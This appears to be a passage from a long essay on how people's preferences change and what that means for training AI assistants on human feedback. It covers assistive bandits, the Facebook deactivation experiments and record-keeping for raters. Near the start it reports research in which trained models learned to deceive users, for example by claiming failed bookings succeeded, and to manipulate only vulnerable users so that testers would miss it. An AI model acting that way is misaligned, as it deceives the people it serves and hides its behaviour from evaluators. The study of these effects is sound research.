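Carroll and colleagues' examples show what an ideal optimizer would do, but not whether ordinary training finds such strategies. Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, in settings such as therapy chats and travel bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users to get good ratings. For example, a booking assistant would tell users that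 a failed booking had gone through.

When only 2% of the simulated users responded well to manipulation, the models also learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving normally with everyone else. A tester who tried such a model on 50 random users would have about a 36% chance of including no vulnerable users. Adding safety training, or using another AI model to filter out bad answers during training, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

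Simulated users may be easier to fool than people, and winning someone's approval within a conversation doesn't show that her preferences have changed. But the experiments show that a system can learn to exploit weaknesses in its feedback without anyone intending it. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 showed a milder version of the problem with real users.

### Helping people who don't yet know what they like

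Some influence is useful, because people often need to try things before they know what they want. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied how a robot could help someone in that position. The title refers to a standard problem in which a gambler faces several slot machines, or "arms", with unknown chances of paying out, and has to balance trying new machines against playing the best one so far.

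In Chan and colleagues' version, the person asks for an arm in each round, but the robot decides which arm to pull. The person then sees whether that arm gave a reward. The robot sees only the requests, so it has to work out from them what the person likes.

A robot that assumes people already know their preferences can leave them worse off. Suppose a man has a favourite restaurant that pleases him half the time. A new one would please him 80% of the time, but his first visit falls on a bad night. If he always chooses the restaurant that has been best so far, he never returns to the new one. The robot sees him ask for his old favourite every night and concludes that he loves it. It would help him more by booking the new one again.

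Chan and colleagues tested this in simulation, using a task with four arms and 50 rounds. The table shows how many more payouts the simulated people got with the robot's help than without it.

| How the simulated person learns | Robot has the right model of their learning | Robot assumes they already know |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best option so far, sometimes a random one | +2.13 | −3.95 |
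| Repeats a choice that has just paid, otherwise switches | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks options in proportion to their chance of being best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that could still turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Plans almost perfectly | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The wrong assumption left people worse off than no help in every row but one. The second kind of person, who switches after every failure, benefited most, although that is a poor strategy without help. The robot could tell from each request exactly whether the previous choice had brought a reward, so it could do the planning. A robot with the wrong model of how someone learns could also do harm, which matters because nobody knows exactly how real people learn. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) extended the problem to people whose dislike of risk also biases their choices.

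When Chan and colleagues let the robot move first, it learned to try every option, watch what the person chose, and then settle on the apparent favourite. That is reasonable for restaurants, but an assistant can't give the clerk a week in each of four careers. The model also assumes that each option's true value to the person stays fixed, so it fits learning, like that of the London commuters, but not tastes that develop through exposure. A robot that keeps booking opera tickets until someone loves opera has changed the preference it was supposed to discover.

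### Informed preferences and good assistants

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) begins an argument from this limitation. It considers the proposal that an AI system should aim at **informed preferences**, much as full-information accounts of well-being do. The proposal handles learning well, because the assistant can disregard a refusal based on a false story about night shifts.

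It doesn't work when a person's values have changed. The clerk could be equally well informed before and after she joined the choir and still value different things. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it also fails for preferences that have adapted to oppressive or addictive surroundings, because the later preference is no more rational than the earlier one. In some of these cases, though, a person who learned that a college place had opened might still want it again.

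Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest aligning a general-purpose assistant with a shared ideal of what a good assistant does, rather than with its user's preferences. A good assistant admits that it may not know what its user wants. When her options are hard to compare, it helps her make an informed choice rather than choosing for her. It lets her values develop without manipulating them, and it respects other people. They argue that developers already do something like this when they ask annotators whether an answer is helpful or harmless, since those questions concern a standard for assistants rather than the annotator's own wishes.

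This has a practical advantage over the eight objectives, because the assistant needn't decide which of the clerk's selves to serve. It can tell her about the new course once, answer her questions and then say no more about it. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow values to change only in "normatively acceptable" ways, so the assistant still needs some criterion of legitimate change. The disputes about a migrant's taste for wheat therefore apply here too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect society to settle the standards collectively, but a society that accepts the certificate rule might not object to an assistant that never questions it.

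### Limits on how far a system may change someone

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on Carroll and colleagues' model but treat influence as something to regulate, since they think no system can avoid it. They track a person's beliefs separately from her preferences, which at least leaves room in the mathematics to tell learning from other changes. They also separate what the AI system does from how its designers present it, because an interface can shape preferences too. The system should then try to improve the person's well-being within five limits:

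- **Inner coherence.** It shouldn't cause too much conflict between her immediate wants and her longer-term goals and values.
- **Reflective endorsement.** She shouldn't strongly regret the course of events when she looks back at the end.
- **Bounded influence.** It shouldn't change her preferences too much or too fast.
- **Epistemic integrity.** It shouldn't add to the factual errors on which her preferences depend.
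- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The fourth limit deals directly with the false story about night shifts. The first two protect less well against adaptive preferences. Giving up on nursing reduces the conflict between the clerk's wishes and her daily life, so it may improve her coherence. Kanwal and Tran also measure her endorsement by the preferences she ends up with, so a system that has lowered her standards may easily pass that test.

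Bounded influence is meant to catch such cases, but it depends on a baseline. Let $d_t$ be the distance, in month $t$, between the preferences she is expected to have with the system and those she would have under the baseline. The rule requires

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} d_t \le B \qquad \text{and} \qquad d_t \le \delta_{\max} \text{ for every } t,$$

where $B$ limits the total change and $\delta_{\max}$ limits the gap at any one time. Suppose that without an assistant the strength of the clerk's wish to be a nurse would fall over four months from 8 out of 10 to 6, 4 and 2. An assistant that keeps finding possible routes into nursing keeps it at 8. The distances are 0, 2, 4 and 6, for a total of 12. If $B$ is 10, the rule forbids this assistant and allows one that lets her give up.

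Kanwal and Tran recognize the general problem. They say a baseline of no intervention helps limit manipulation but is inadequate where a person's existing path reflects discrimination, addiction or violence. In education, they suggest comparing the system with a human tutor. For the clerk, a good careers adviser might be the right comparison, but choosing that baseline assumes that her wish to be a nurse is worth keeping alive.

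Their proposal is also far from ready for a developer to use. It doesn't set the size of any limit, say how to measure the distance between two sets of preferences, or include any experiments. Empowerment has no formula of its own, although it may be the most useful of the five for someone like the clerk, because an assistant can tell her when nursing applications close without knowing whether she has lost interest or given up hope.

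## Which tests separate the four changes, and where each fails

A developer deciding how much weight to give the clerk's answers needs to know why she lost interest in nursing. The table lists five tests drawn from the cases so far, with the result to expect from each test if only one of the four changes has happened.

| Test | Adaptive preference | Hedonic adaptation | Learning | Taste change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
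| Reopen the option | Her old preference tends to return | She takes the option, which she wanted all along | Her new preference lasts | Her new preference lasts |
| Supply information or a trial | Little effect, unless she also holds a false belief | Little effect | Her preference follows the evidence | Little effect |
| Ask for a trade-off instead of a rating | She would give up less for the option than before | She would give up as much as before | The amount changes | The amount changes |
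| Have people rate common reference items | The lost option drops, but similar ones may not | Her own situation rises and the rest stay put | Items that the new fact concerns move | Items with the quality she now values move |
| Tell her what caused the preference and ask if she endorses it | She may drop it | She has no new preference to explain | She endorses it if the fact is true | She usually endorses it |

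If her ratings of *all* the reference items have moved, she has probably recalibrated the scale.

The trade-off and new-information tests do little to separate an adaptive preference from a change of taste. A researcher needs the other three tests to do that, and each of them can fail.

### Where the tests work and where they mislead

Elster's reversibility test, which reopens the option, worked well in the sour-grapes experiments on failure, where people who had played down a top score enjoyed it as much as anyone once they got it. Pedersen (2020), in *Greener grass or sour grapes?*, notes that people with a strong drive to achieve were an exception. They mostly didn't play the score down, and they correctly predicted that a big improvement would please them. So even when a group has adapted on average, a particular member may not have. The test misleads about Atkin's rice eaters, whose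 taste came from scarcity but persisted after the scarcity ended.

A short trial was enough for the London commuters. A trial would be harder to interpret for Callard's music student, because a term of listening trains her ear as well as informing her. If she loves symphonies by the summer, she may have discovered a taste she already had or acquired a new one.

Trade-off questions revealed the colostomy patients' wish for normal function, which their moods did not show, but they work much less well for Facebook. Sunstein (2026), in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, describes a survey in which some Americans said what they would pay to use various platforms and others said what they would want in return for giving them up. The median Facebook user would pay $5 a month to use it but would want $99 a month to stop. People often ask about twice as much to give something up as they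 would pay to get it, but here the ratio is about 20. Sunstein suggests that some users were protesting at a charge for something that had always been free. Being asked to pay also makes people think about what else they could buy. A researcher who asked the first question in January and the second in June would therefore measure a twentyfold rise in Facebook's value even if users' preferences had not changed.

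Common reference items helped with the lung and diabetes patients. Each group ranked its own disease differently than healthy people did, but not the other group's disease. Anchoring vignettes would give misleading results for a widow in Singur who was reluctant to complain.

The endorsement test gives a sensible result for the migrant's taste for rice. But Wu's experiment with swapped answers shows that people can endorse a choice they didn't make. One rater chose an answer that explained how Lucifer came to be linked with the planet Venus. When the next page presented the other answer as her choice, she praised it as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors. Wu also cites earlier experiments in which secretly reversing people's choices between faces influenced their later choices. Asking someone to defend a preference may therefore strengthen or even create it.

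Using several tests helps most when they fail for different reasons. Reopening an option and asking a person whether she endorses her preference can both fail if she has been deprived all her life, because she has no earlier preference to return to and may see nothing odd about her current one. Comparing her with similar people who had the option is then more informative.

### Paid to leave Facebook

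*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment whose results fit several of these explanations. The researchers recruited 2,743 Facebook users and asked how much each would need to be paid to deactivate their account for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. The median answer was $100. About 61% asked for less than $102, and the researchers randomly assigned these people either to be paid to deactivate or to carry on as usual.

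The people who left spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news, but their political views were less polarized. Their well-being rose slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations on a combined index. Several weeks after they were free to return, they reported using the Facebook app less than the comparison group, and they were more likely to have deleted it.

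The people who left Facebook also valued it less afterward. According to Sunstein, their median price for another month away was about $86. That isn't directly comparable with the original $100, because the earlier figure included people who had asked for too much to take part. A better comparison, with the group that stayed, also shows that leaving lowered people's valuations.

**Learning** is a natural explanation, since the month was a trial of life without Facebook and on average it went well. But if people had learned that they were happier without it, it is puzzling that they wanted $86 to leave again. Sunstein suggests that they may have adjusted their earlier figure only a little, or not connected a slight improvement in mood with being off Facebook. They may also have cared about things other than mood, such as following the news or keeping up with friends. In that case the month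 could have taught them the drawbacks of leaving as well as the benefits.

**A broken habit** would count as a change of taste. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) summarizes the best evidence for it, which comes from a later experiment with about 2,000 American adults. For three weeks in 2020, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use. These participants used social media 56 minutes a day less than the comparison group. Six weeks after the payments ended, the difference was 12 minutes, about a fifth of what it had been.

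The difference shrank gradually, as we'd expect if a habit was slowly rebuilding. If people had learned that they preferred to use social media less, more of the reduction should have lasted. But economists use "habit formation" for any effect of past use on later use, and Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that this effect could reflect learning.

The same experiment suggests that people's social media use can change without any change in what they want. The researchers gave some participants a tool for setting their own daily limits, and 89% used it without being paid to. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, and on average they would have paid $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. They evidently wanted to use social media less than they did. Some of the people who left Facebook in 2018 may also have wanted to use it less all along, and a month away may have made that easier.

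**Sour grapes** has the least support. The participants had agreed to leave Facebook, knew they could return after four weeks, and could point to the money as their reason for being away. They also still used Facebook less once they could return. This doesn't quite rule out sour grapes, since someone who spends a month telling her friends that Facebook is a waste of time may go on believing it.

A shorter experiment had the opposite result. In *The economic effects of Facebook*, Mosquera, Odunowo and colleagues (2019) found that users valued a week of Facebook at $67, and valued it more after a week without it. They suggest that people missed the information or that Facebook may be addictive. This result is less secure because only 151 people were randomly assigned and finished the final survey, according to an appendix table in Allcott and colleagues' paper. But both findings could be right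 if people miss Facebook badly in the first week and less by the fourth.

Three further measurements would help to decide between the explanations:

| Measurement | If people learned | If a habit broke | If it was sour grapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask people beforehand how they expect to feel during the month, and afterwards how they felt | Valuations fall most among those who had been too gloomy about leaving | Surprise makes little difference | Surprise makes little difference |
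| Return half the accounts, chosen at random, two weeks before asking for valuations | Both halves give similar valuations | Valuations start to recover as people use Facebook again | Valuations are lower among people who are still locked out |
| Later, pay some people to use Facebook as much as they used to for three weeks | Valuations stay low | Valuations rise | They have already recovered |

The last measurement is imperfect because renewed use could also remind people why they liked Facebook. But asking people whether they had broken a habit would be worse. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021), the original paper on the 2020 experiment, found evidence that people pay little attention to how their present use affects their later use.

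### Thirty raters out of a hundred

Confusing these explanations can reverse a decision. Suppose a developer asks 100 people whether an assistant should only answer questions about official forms (the basic service) or also fill them in (the full service), and 55 prefer the basic service while 45 prefer the full one. The developer then finds that 30 of the 55 have never been offered the full service, suspects that their preferences are adaptive, and leaves them out. The full service now wins 45 to 25. In a reward model fitted to the answers, the basic service would go from 0.2 points above the full service to about 0.6 points below it.

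Now suppose that all 100 people had used both services for months, and that those 30 disliked the full one because it made mistakes they had to correct. Their answers would look the same. If the developer again left them out because people who choose less have usually adapted, doing so would overturn an informed majority.

Giving the 30 partial weight doesn't avoid the problem. If each of their answers counts as a fraction $w$ of a vote, the basic service gets $25 + 30w$ votes and wins only if $w$ is more than two-thirds. The developer would have to know fairly precisely how far to trust the 30, and can't work that out just from the fact that they were never offered the full service. Some may have given up on it, but others may never have heard of it, or may correctly expect to dislike it.

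It would be better to let the 30 try the full service. If five of them changed their minds, the vote would be tied at 50 each, and if six did, the full service would win 51 to 49. The developer should also apply the same standard to the 45 who prefer the full service. If 20 of them have never used the basic one, excluding everyone who knows only one service leaves 25 votes on each side.

### What to record with human feedback

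To tell these cases apart, the developer would need to know which options each rater knew about and had tried. For chatbots, that includes the answers the rater had to choose from. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that the values people want answers to express vary far more than the values expressed by 21 leading language models. For example, someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" might want a religious answer. When four answers were drawn from a model in the usual way, an average of only 15% of the sets included one that expressed traditional values. Asking the model for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%.

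Someone who wants a religious answer but sees only secular ones will pick the best of those every time, so her record may look just like that of someone who wanted a secular answer. Keeping the rejected answers in the record doesn't help if none of them was what she wanted.

Raters may also ignore some of what is on the screen. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracks raters' gaze across the prompt and the two answers, and suggests recording how they read as well as what they choose. If a rater barely looked at the answer she rejected, her choice is weak evidence that she liked it less.

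Developers also need **repeated answers over time**. Ghafouri and colleagues say that most widely used feedback datasets can't reveal unstable preferences, because the same person rarely rates the same answer twice. They recommend repeating some items in later sessions, rewording others and varying the order. Rewording matters because a rater can score the same sentence consistently but score a paraphrase of it differently. One person gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to nearly the same request in other words.

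Repeats can also show which judgements to rely on. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* checked how often people repeated their choices, then tested models only on pairs where a rater had called one answer much better. This gave a clearer signal but left out the close calls.

Questions about **trade-offs** are easy to add. A developer could ask how much longer a rater would wait for the answer she prefers, or what she would pay to keep the assistant for another month. Given the results of the Facebook surveys, it would be unwise to take any single amount literally. Changes in her answer to the same question are the useful evidence.

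**Reasons** are most useful when someone can check them. A developer can investigate "The full service gets my address wrong" but not "I just prefer the basic one." People explained their choices in 44% of the 233,319 comparisons in the dataset that Zhang and colleagues later collected, so gathering reasons on a large scale is feasible. But reasons won't reveal every influence on a choice. Chen and Zheng review evidence that people tend to judge assertive answers more factual than they are, and few raters would give assertiveness as their reason.

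Some of this testing is cheap. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 people about two years after they had first rated chatbots for the PRISM collection. Participants rated and ranked four models and said what they would pay for them. At £12 an hour for an average of 52 minutes, their pay cost about £5,500, or roughly 8p for each of the 67,821 judgements. Finding people again is harder, since only about a third of the original 1,500 took part. Of those who did, 92% still endorsed the preferences they had originally stated, but people whose views had changed may have been less likely to return.

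Trials cost more than repeating comparisons or collecting explanations. Suppose a developer pays 30 raters £12 an hour to make 10,000 one-minute comparisons, which costs £2,000. Repeating 500 of them would add £100, and collecting a one-minute explanation for 1,000 would add £200. Giving each rater five hours with the full service would add £1,800. The developer could save money by offering trials only when a few raters changing their minds would alter the decision, as in a vote of 55 to 45.

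Asking *why* an option was closed to a rater also raises a privacy problem. The answer may involve poverty, illness or a controlling husband, and she may reasonably not want a technology company to keep a record of it. The developer could ask only whether she had been able to try the option, but that would make it harder to tell sour grapes from a lack of information.

Better records still wouldn't show whether all raters were answering the same question. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Both could answer consistently for years without either changing her mind. Interviews about how raters understand the instructions would be more useful here than more repeat ratings.

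A single session also can't show how an assistant affects someone over months, however many measures it includes. The models Kirk and colleagues trained on people's preferences were more popular than the original model, but also more sycophantic and more likely to form relationships with users. By the time a later survey revealed any harm, the assistant might have changed the preferences users would judge it by.

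Some preferences concern options that no individual can choose. Sunstein describes a study by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues in which American college students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for a month. But they would have paid $28 for everyone at their college, including themselves, to leave it together. Neither their daily use of TikTok nor the $59 showed this preference. Similarly, a student who relies on a chatbot for her essays because her classmates do might give it a thumbs-up every evening and still prefer that none of them had it.
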